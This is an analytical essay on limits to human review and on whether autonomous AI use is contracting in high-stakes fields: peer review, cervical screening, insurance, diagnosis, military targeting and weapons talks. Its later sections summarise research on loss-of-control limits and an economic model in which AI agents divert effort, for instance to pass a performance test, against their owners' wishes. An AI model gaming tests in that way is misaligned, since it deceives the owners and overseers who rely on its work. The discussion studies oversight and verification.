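In 2007 the US patent office tried to limit the size of applications and how often an applicant could file follow-up applications on the same invention. An applicant who wanted more than 25 claims, or more than five that stand on their own, would have had to search for earlier inventions and explain how each claim differed from them. This was close to the extra pathway that Naito proposes, since applicants could have exceeded the limit only by doing work that would otherwise fall to the examiner.

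An inventor and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued, and a federal judge blocked the rules the day before they were due to start. The judge later held that the office had no power to make rules changing applicants' substantive rights. The office withdrew them in 2009 while an appeal was pending, so nobody knows whether they would have made examination faster or better. The case confirms Naito's concern that limits on access to a public office may need new legislation. Private bodies such as arXiv and ICLR, by contrast, changed their rules by announcing them.

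### A limit on the reviewer: cervical slides

American laboratories have worked under a different kind of limit for more than three decades. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid staff by the slide to check cervical smears for cancer, and that overworked screeners were missing cases. Congress responded with a law under which a screener may read no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of nearly five minutes per slide.

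The figure of 100 is a maximum, and a supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on measured performance and reconsider it every six months. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that screeners passed as normal. These rules address a weakness in Naito's cap, which an institution would set too high if its reviewers had got worse without anyone noticing.

Regulators had to adapt the limit when machines began to pick out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the screener looks only at those parts, the slide counts as half a slide. If the screener sees something suspicious and then examines the whole slide, it counts as one and a half. A screener who examines a fifth of the slides in full can therefore read about 142 a day, and one who finds nothing suspicious can read 200.

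The new count may have allowed too many slides. Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that screeners using one of these machines became significantly less accurate when they read more than 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended an average of no more than 70 a day by the official count. The machine had reduced the area people had to look at, but apparently had not reduced the attention they needed by as much. A hospital or court that lets staff approve more items because AI has checked them first could make the same mistake, and would have to measure how many errors its staff catch to find out.

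These studies show that detection falls when screeners work too fast, which is good evidence for having a limit. They are weaker evidence for the effect of the law. The law introduced rescreening and competence tests along with the limit, so comparing the years before and after could not separate their effects.

Even so, the slide limit is the most likely to have protected careful review. It applies to the reviewer, so nobody can get round it by submitting under another name. Slides are easy to count, inspectors can check the records, and regulators can change how much each slide counts when the technology changes. The limit also doesn't restrict patients' access. If more women come for screening, the laboratory has to hire more screeners, and the fee for each slide helps pay for them.

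That last condition is missing in much of the work that worries Naito. This limit succeeded in a field with a bounded caseload, since the number of cervical slides depends on how many women attend screening. Naito thinks limits on submissions are unnecessary in such fields. Journals and conferences mostly rely on volunteers, and no fee pays for additional reviewers. If ICLR held its reviewers to their present four or so reviews each, 60,000 submissions would require about 55,000 reviewers, three times as many as in 2026. Without enough reviewers, papers would wait or get fewer reviews.

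### Reading less of each paper

Arbuzov and colleagues would resolve this by changing how conferences use reviewers' time. Under their plan, every submission names one author who must do a share of the reading. For each 1,000 papers, an AI system first turns back about 200 that are badly written or contain basic errors. Twenty people then rank each of the remaining 800 from a short summary, and only the best 300 get three full reviews. If ranking ten summaries takes one hour and a full review takes two, the process takes 3,400 hours instead of 6,000. In the simulation, the conference accepts 95.5% of the papers that belong between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the present system.

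The duty comes to 3.4 hours per submission whether a conference receives 1,000 papers or 60,000, so the total reading grows no faster than the number of people required to do it. Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA telescope already use this kind of ranking. They rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten, and have ranked more than 8,000 this way.

The gain in quality is much less certain than the saving in time. The simulation assumes that someone who spends six minutes on a summary judges a paper as accurately as someone who spends two hours on the full text. A short text can convey an astronomer's proposal fairly well because the proposal is a plan, but the merit of a finished study depends on evidence that the summary leaves out. AI would also draft the summaries, and if fluent wording already hides weak research in full papers, it could hide more in a few paragraphs. Conferences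 can drop the AI screening by spending 0.4 more hours per submission, but 700 of every 1,000 papers would still get no written review.

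## Is AI use shrinking where errors are most costly?

Caps on submissions limit how much work people send to reviewers. Naito also predicted more broadly that, as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use will shrink in fields where errors cause large losses. If that were happening, hospitals, insurers and armed forces would be letting AI do less on its own than before.

### What would count as contraction

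The clearest sign of shrinking use would be a ban on an existing use. Organisations could also narrow an AI system's permissions, for example by letting it draft prescriptions but not send them. Or people could take part in more decisions, so that AI makes a smaller share of them alone.

Each of these signs can mislead. Banning a use of AI that nobody has adopted yet prevents growth but doesn't reduce current use. AI's share of decisions can also fall while the number it makes rises. If AI alone decides 10 of 1,000 prescription renewals one year and 50 of 10,000 the next, its share halves but its decisions increase fivefold. Autonomous use can also look smaller than it is, because a person who signs without reading still counts as the decision-maker. Even a real decline may not have the cause Naito expects, which is growing capability. An organisation might instead cut back because of a scandal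 or a poor tool.

Yearly counts of the high-stakes decisions that AI makes alone would answer much of this question, but hardly anyone publishes them. Anthropic's figures on its customers' agents show less human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones, but they do not separate out the tasks where an error would do the most harm. Most of the evidence therefore consists of laws, proposals and individual cases.

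### Therapy and insurance denials

In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or treat clients directly. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier.

These laws restrict what AI may do, and some companies had to withdraw or change products. But the laws apply to products and services offered as therapy. They probably don't cover someone telling a general-purpose chatbot about their depression, so the number of people who turn to AI for this kind of help could keep growing.

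States have also restricted health insurers. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars the reviewers who assess treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review these denials individually.

California's law limits automated denials of treatment but still lets insurers approve it automatically. This distinction is sensible if a wrongful denial usually does more harm than a wrongful approval. An insurer can therefore obey the law while making more decisions without a person than before.

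A required signature does not guarantee a proper review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The software was simpler than current AI, but the case shows how a company could have doctors sign off on every decision with almost no review.

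Meanwhile, the federal government has expanded automated screening. In January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which contractors use AI to help assess requests for certain treatments. A clinician must review each denial, but the contractors earn a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to deny more requests.

### Uses that researchers would rule out

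In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, and both countries can still use AI to analyse warnings or advise commanders. Neither country had publicly given AI the decision to launch, so the agreement rules out a future use without ending any known one.

Mitchell and Ghosh, two of the researchers who want better conditions for overseers, also used a nuclear false alarm as the main historical example in an earlier paper with colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). The paper describes how warning computers in 1980 wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example supports keeping a person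 in the decision, but that person also needed independent evidence, because someone who saw only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it.

The paper ranks AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the AI's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the AI chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set, and the researchers argue that nobody should build one. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

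They reached this view by listing how greater autonomy might affect 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Such a list can identify risks but cannot show how likely they are or whether the benefits outweigh them. The researchers conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", although their own analysis suggests that more autonomy could improve efficiency and assistance.

Software companies have moved in the other direction, and their coding agents need less human approval than earlier versions did. These agents already write and run their own code, and Anthropic's agent now uses an automatic checker by default. Developers still restrict what the agents can access, so the agents fall short of the paper's highest level.

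Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, propose limits that an organisation could apply one system at a time (*Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). The organisation first considers the setting and the task together. An army that uses AI to transcribe old documents runs much less risk than one that uses it to select targets. The organisation then gives the system only the tools and permissions it needs. For instance, a hospital might let an AI system check stock in its pharmacy database but not place orders.

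The playbook rules out AI for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits or safeguards. It is mainly about AI that escapes human control, so it is less relevant to ordinary mistakes, such as an error in a discharge note. But its basic rule, that a system should have no more access than its task requires, would also reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes.

Stix and colleagues do not expect organisations to keep to such limits. They forecast growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in riskier settings with broader permissions, and consider it implausible that society will resist it for long. They agree with much of Naito's advice but predict the opposite trend. Their forecast is also theoretical, but companies are under little legal pressure to limit their AI use in this way. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated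 safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but most such efforts remained voluntary.

### Diagnosis and prescribing without a doctor

Some medical regulators have allowed AI to do more on its own. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without needing a clinician to interpret them. In the trial behind the decision, the system detected about 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of patients without the disease. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, so the main decision the system makes alone is that someone can wait for their next screening.

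In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal and passes the rest to people. Like the retinal system, it works alone on the cases it classifies as healthy, where its worst possible error is missing a disease.

Prescribing is a larger step, because the patient may take a drug based on the AI's decision. Politico reported in January 2026 that Utah had begun a trial with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. The trial excludes controlled substances such as strong painkillers. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the AI handles that class alone.

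If physicians found no errors in those 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would contain 120 errors.

These tasks are narrow, and regulators kept the most dangerous drugs out of Utah's trial. But in each case, a regulator saw evidence that the AI performed well and the AI then began making decisions that clinicians used to make, which is nearly the opposite of what Naito predicted.

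### Maven and the strike on Minab

The most serious case comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The American software company Palantir makes Maven, a system that combines military data and helps commanders find targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India.

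Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts could both be true. If an old record listed the school as a military building, Maven could have processed the record correctly and still have helped the mistake reach a commander faster. Palantir could then be right about its software, and officers could still have relied on it too much. To find out, investigators would need to know when someone last updated the record, who received the warnings and how long anyone spent on the target.

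The pace alone does not prove that people reviewed the targets in name only. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could cover in one eight-hour shift, and a large military could provide that many. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war. But if a small team approved them all that day, it would have had very little time for each.

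If a person approved every strike, autonomous use did not grow in the strict sense of AI making decisions alone. But the military still relied heavily on AI in work where an error can kill a hundred people. Counting only fully autonomous decisions would miss this growth in AI use, which is a reason to record how long people spend on each decision as well as whether they approved it.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

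For 13 years, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed that experts should spend two years drawing up rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

News outlets disagreed about how much progress this was. The Science Diplomat presented it as an advance, but *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the conference postponed the issue until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from Russia and the United States. The American delegation had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

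The decision may eventually lead to a ban or limits on what such weapons may do. For now, it does not require any country to give up a weapon or stop developing one. Countries that expect binding rules in a few years may even have a reason to develop their weapons before then.

### Who pays for unchecked errors?

Companies may expand AI use even where errors are very costly, because other people bear much of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this with a variable, ℓ, for what a firm pays when unchecked AI output goes wrong. It includes damages, insurance premiums and lost business. The firm chooses a checking budget, B, to minimise:

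C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

C(B) is what the firm spends on checking, and L is how much AI output it uses. 1 − τ is the share of output that departs from what people intended, and s is the share the firm verifies, which rises with B. If ℓ is zero, unchecked errors cost the firm nothing, so it has no financial reason to check.

Suppose 1% of a firm's AI outputs are harmful and each of those does $10,000 of damage, so an unchecked output causes an average of $100 of harm. Checking catches every harmful output and costs from almost nothing for the easiest outputs to check to $100 for the hardest. The firm earns $20 per output, which is also the output's whole benefit to society. The table gives averages per output when the firm chooses the cheapest amount of checking.

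| What the firm pays per harmful output (ℓ) | Share of outputs checked | Firm's cost of checking and damages | Firm's profit | Harm to others that the firm does not pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100% | $50.00 | −$30.00 | $0 |
| $5,000 | 50% | $37.50 | −$17.50 | $25 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $9.50 | $10.50 | $81 |
| $0 | 0% | $0 | $20.00 | $100 |

In this example, a firm that pays for half or all of the damage would lose money by using the AI, so it would not use it. A firm that pays a tenth makes $10.50 per output while others bear $81 of harm. The firm stops using the AI only if it must pay more than about 23% of the damage.

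If the AI improves so that only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a firm that pays for all the damage would check a tenth of its outputs, at a total cost of $9.50 per output, including damages, and would make a profit. Full liability therefore leads the firm to avoid the weaker AI and adopt the better one. When firms pay for the harm they cause, improvements in AI give them a reason to use it more, even in work where errors are costly.

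Catalini and colleagues also propose a cap on how much AI output an organisation may use. Naito's cap depends only on how much people can review, but theirs rises as the AI improves. Suppose an organisation checks half of all outputs and will accept ten harmful unchecked ones a month. It can use 2,000 outputs a month if 1% are harmful, and 20,000 if 0.1% are.

Their theory predicts that firms will hire experts to check AI where failure is expensive for the firm, such as in healthcare, finance and defence. Utah's prescribing trial partly fits, since Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and an insurer that expects to pay for errors has a reason to ask how the company checks for them. Defence fits less well. American law bars most claims for damages that arise from combat, so a wrong strike can do grave harm and still cost the military and its suppliers little in court.

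The researchers only sketch this part of their theory and do not estimate ℓ for any industry. Firms also have reasons to be careful besides the threat of a court judgment, including professional ethics and the risk of losing a licence. The theory is therefore better at explaining why some firms might not hold back than at predicting how many will.

### Do owners spend too little on verification?

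Firms that ignore some of the harm they cause may still check enough by some measures. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to tasks their owners do not want. For example, a coding agent might spend its effort on passing a performance test instead of writing good software. When agents divert more capacity, a loss that affects every firm becomes more likely.

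Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes diversion less rewarding for the agent. Each further reduction is harder to achieve. In the model, cutting the reward for diversion to a quarter of its original level costs four times as much as halving it.

When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for workers and pushes up wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which gives agents more reason to divert capacity. No single firm takes this effect into account, so without the risk of a common loss, firms would spend slightly too much on verification for the amount of AI they have. With that risk, verification also protects other firms, and firms spend too little if this protection outweighs the wage effect.

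A small shift of spending from new AI capacity to verification is more clearly beneficial when a common loss is possible. In the model, the shift raises welfare because agents divert less while useful output hardly changes. But firms would have to act together, since each owner assumes it cannot affect the risk of a common loss.

In Pinter's model with one sector, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises welfare under the model's main assumptions. In an example with two sectors, adding capacity in one sector can raise welfare, because higher prices in the other encourage the agents there to do more useful work. The model leaves out honest mistakes, such as when an agent tries to fix a program and fails without diverting anything. The results therefore apply to AI that pursues the wrong goal, and only loosely to errors such as a wrong dose in a medical summary.

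### A forecast or a recommendation?

Naito's prediction has not held so far. Legislators have restricted AI in therapy and insurance, but regulators have allowed it to diagnose and prescribe, and armed forces have used it to choose targets faster. The restrictions mostly came from outside the firms, and greater capability was rarely the stated reason. Some restrictions, such as California's freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars, would end if the AI improved.

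AI use could still shrink later. In Naito's threshold model, it can expand for years before hidden errors surface and a crisis forces organisations to cut back. What organisations do after a major failure would test this version. If they still used less AI several years later, even though it had improved, Naito would have a good case. If they suspended it, corrected the fault and then expanded its use again, the prediction would have failed there too.

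The argument is stronger as advice, but it applies to fewer uses than Naito suggests. Where a firm can pay for the harm and injured people can trace it, liability may work better than a cap, because it discourages unreliable AI and lets firms expand once the AI improves. Liability cannot do this for nuclear weapons, since no firm or government could compensate the victims of a nuclear war, or for much of combat, where the people harmed can rarely claim compensation. Limits on AI are easiest to justify in those cases because the harm is irreversible and the people who choose to use the AI do not pay for it. Both reasons would hold whether or not AI became more capable.
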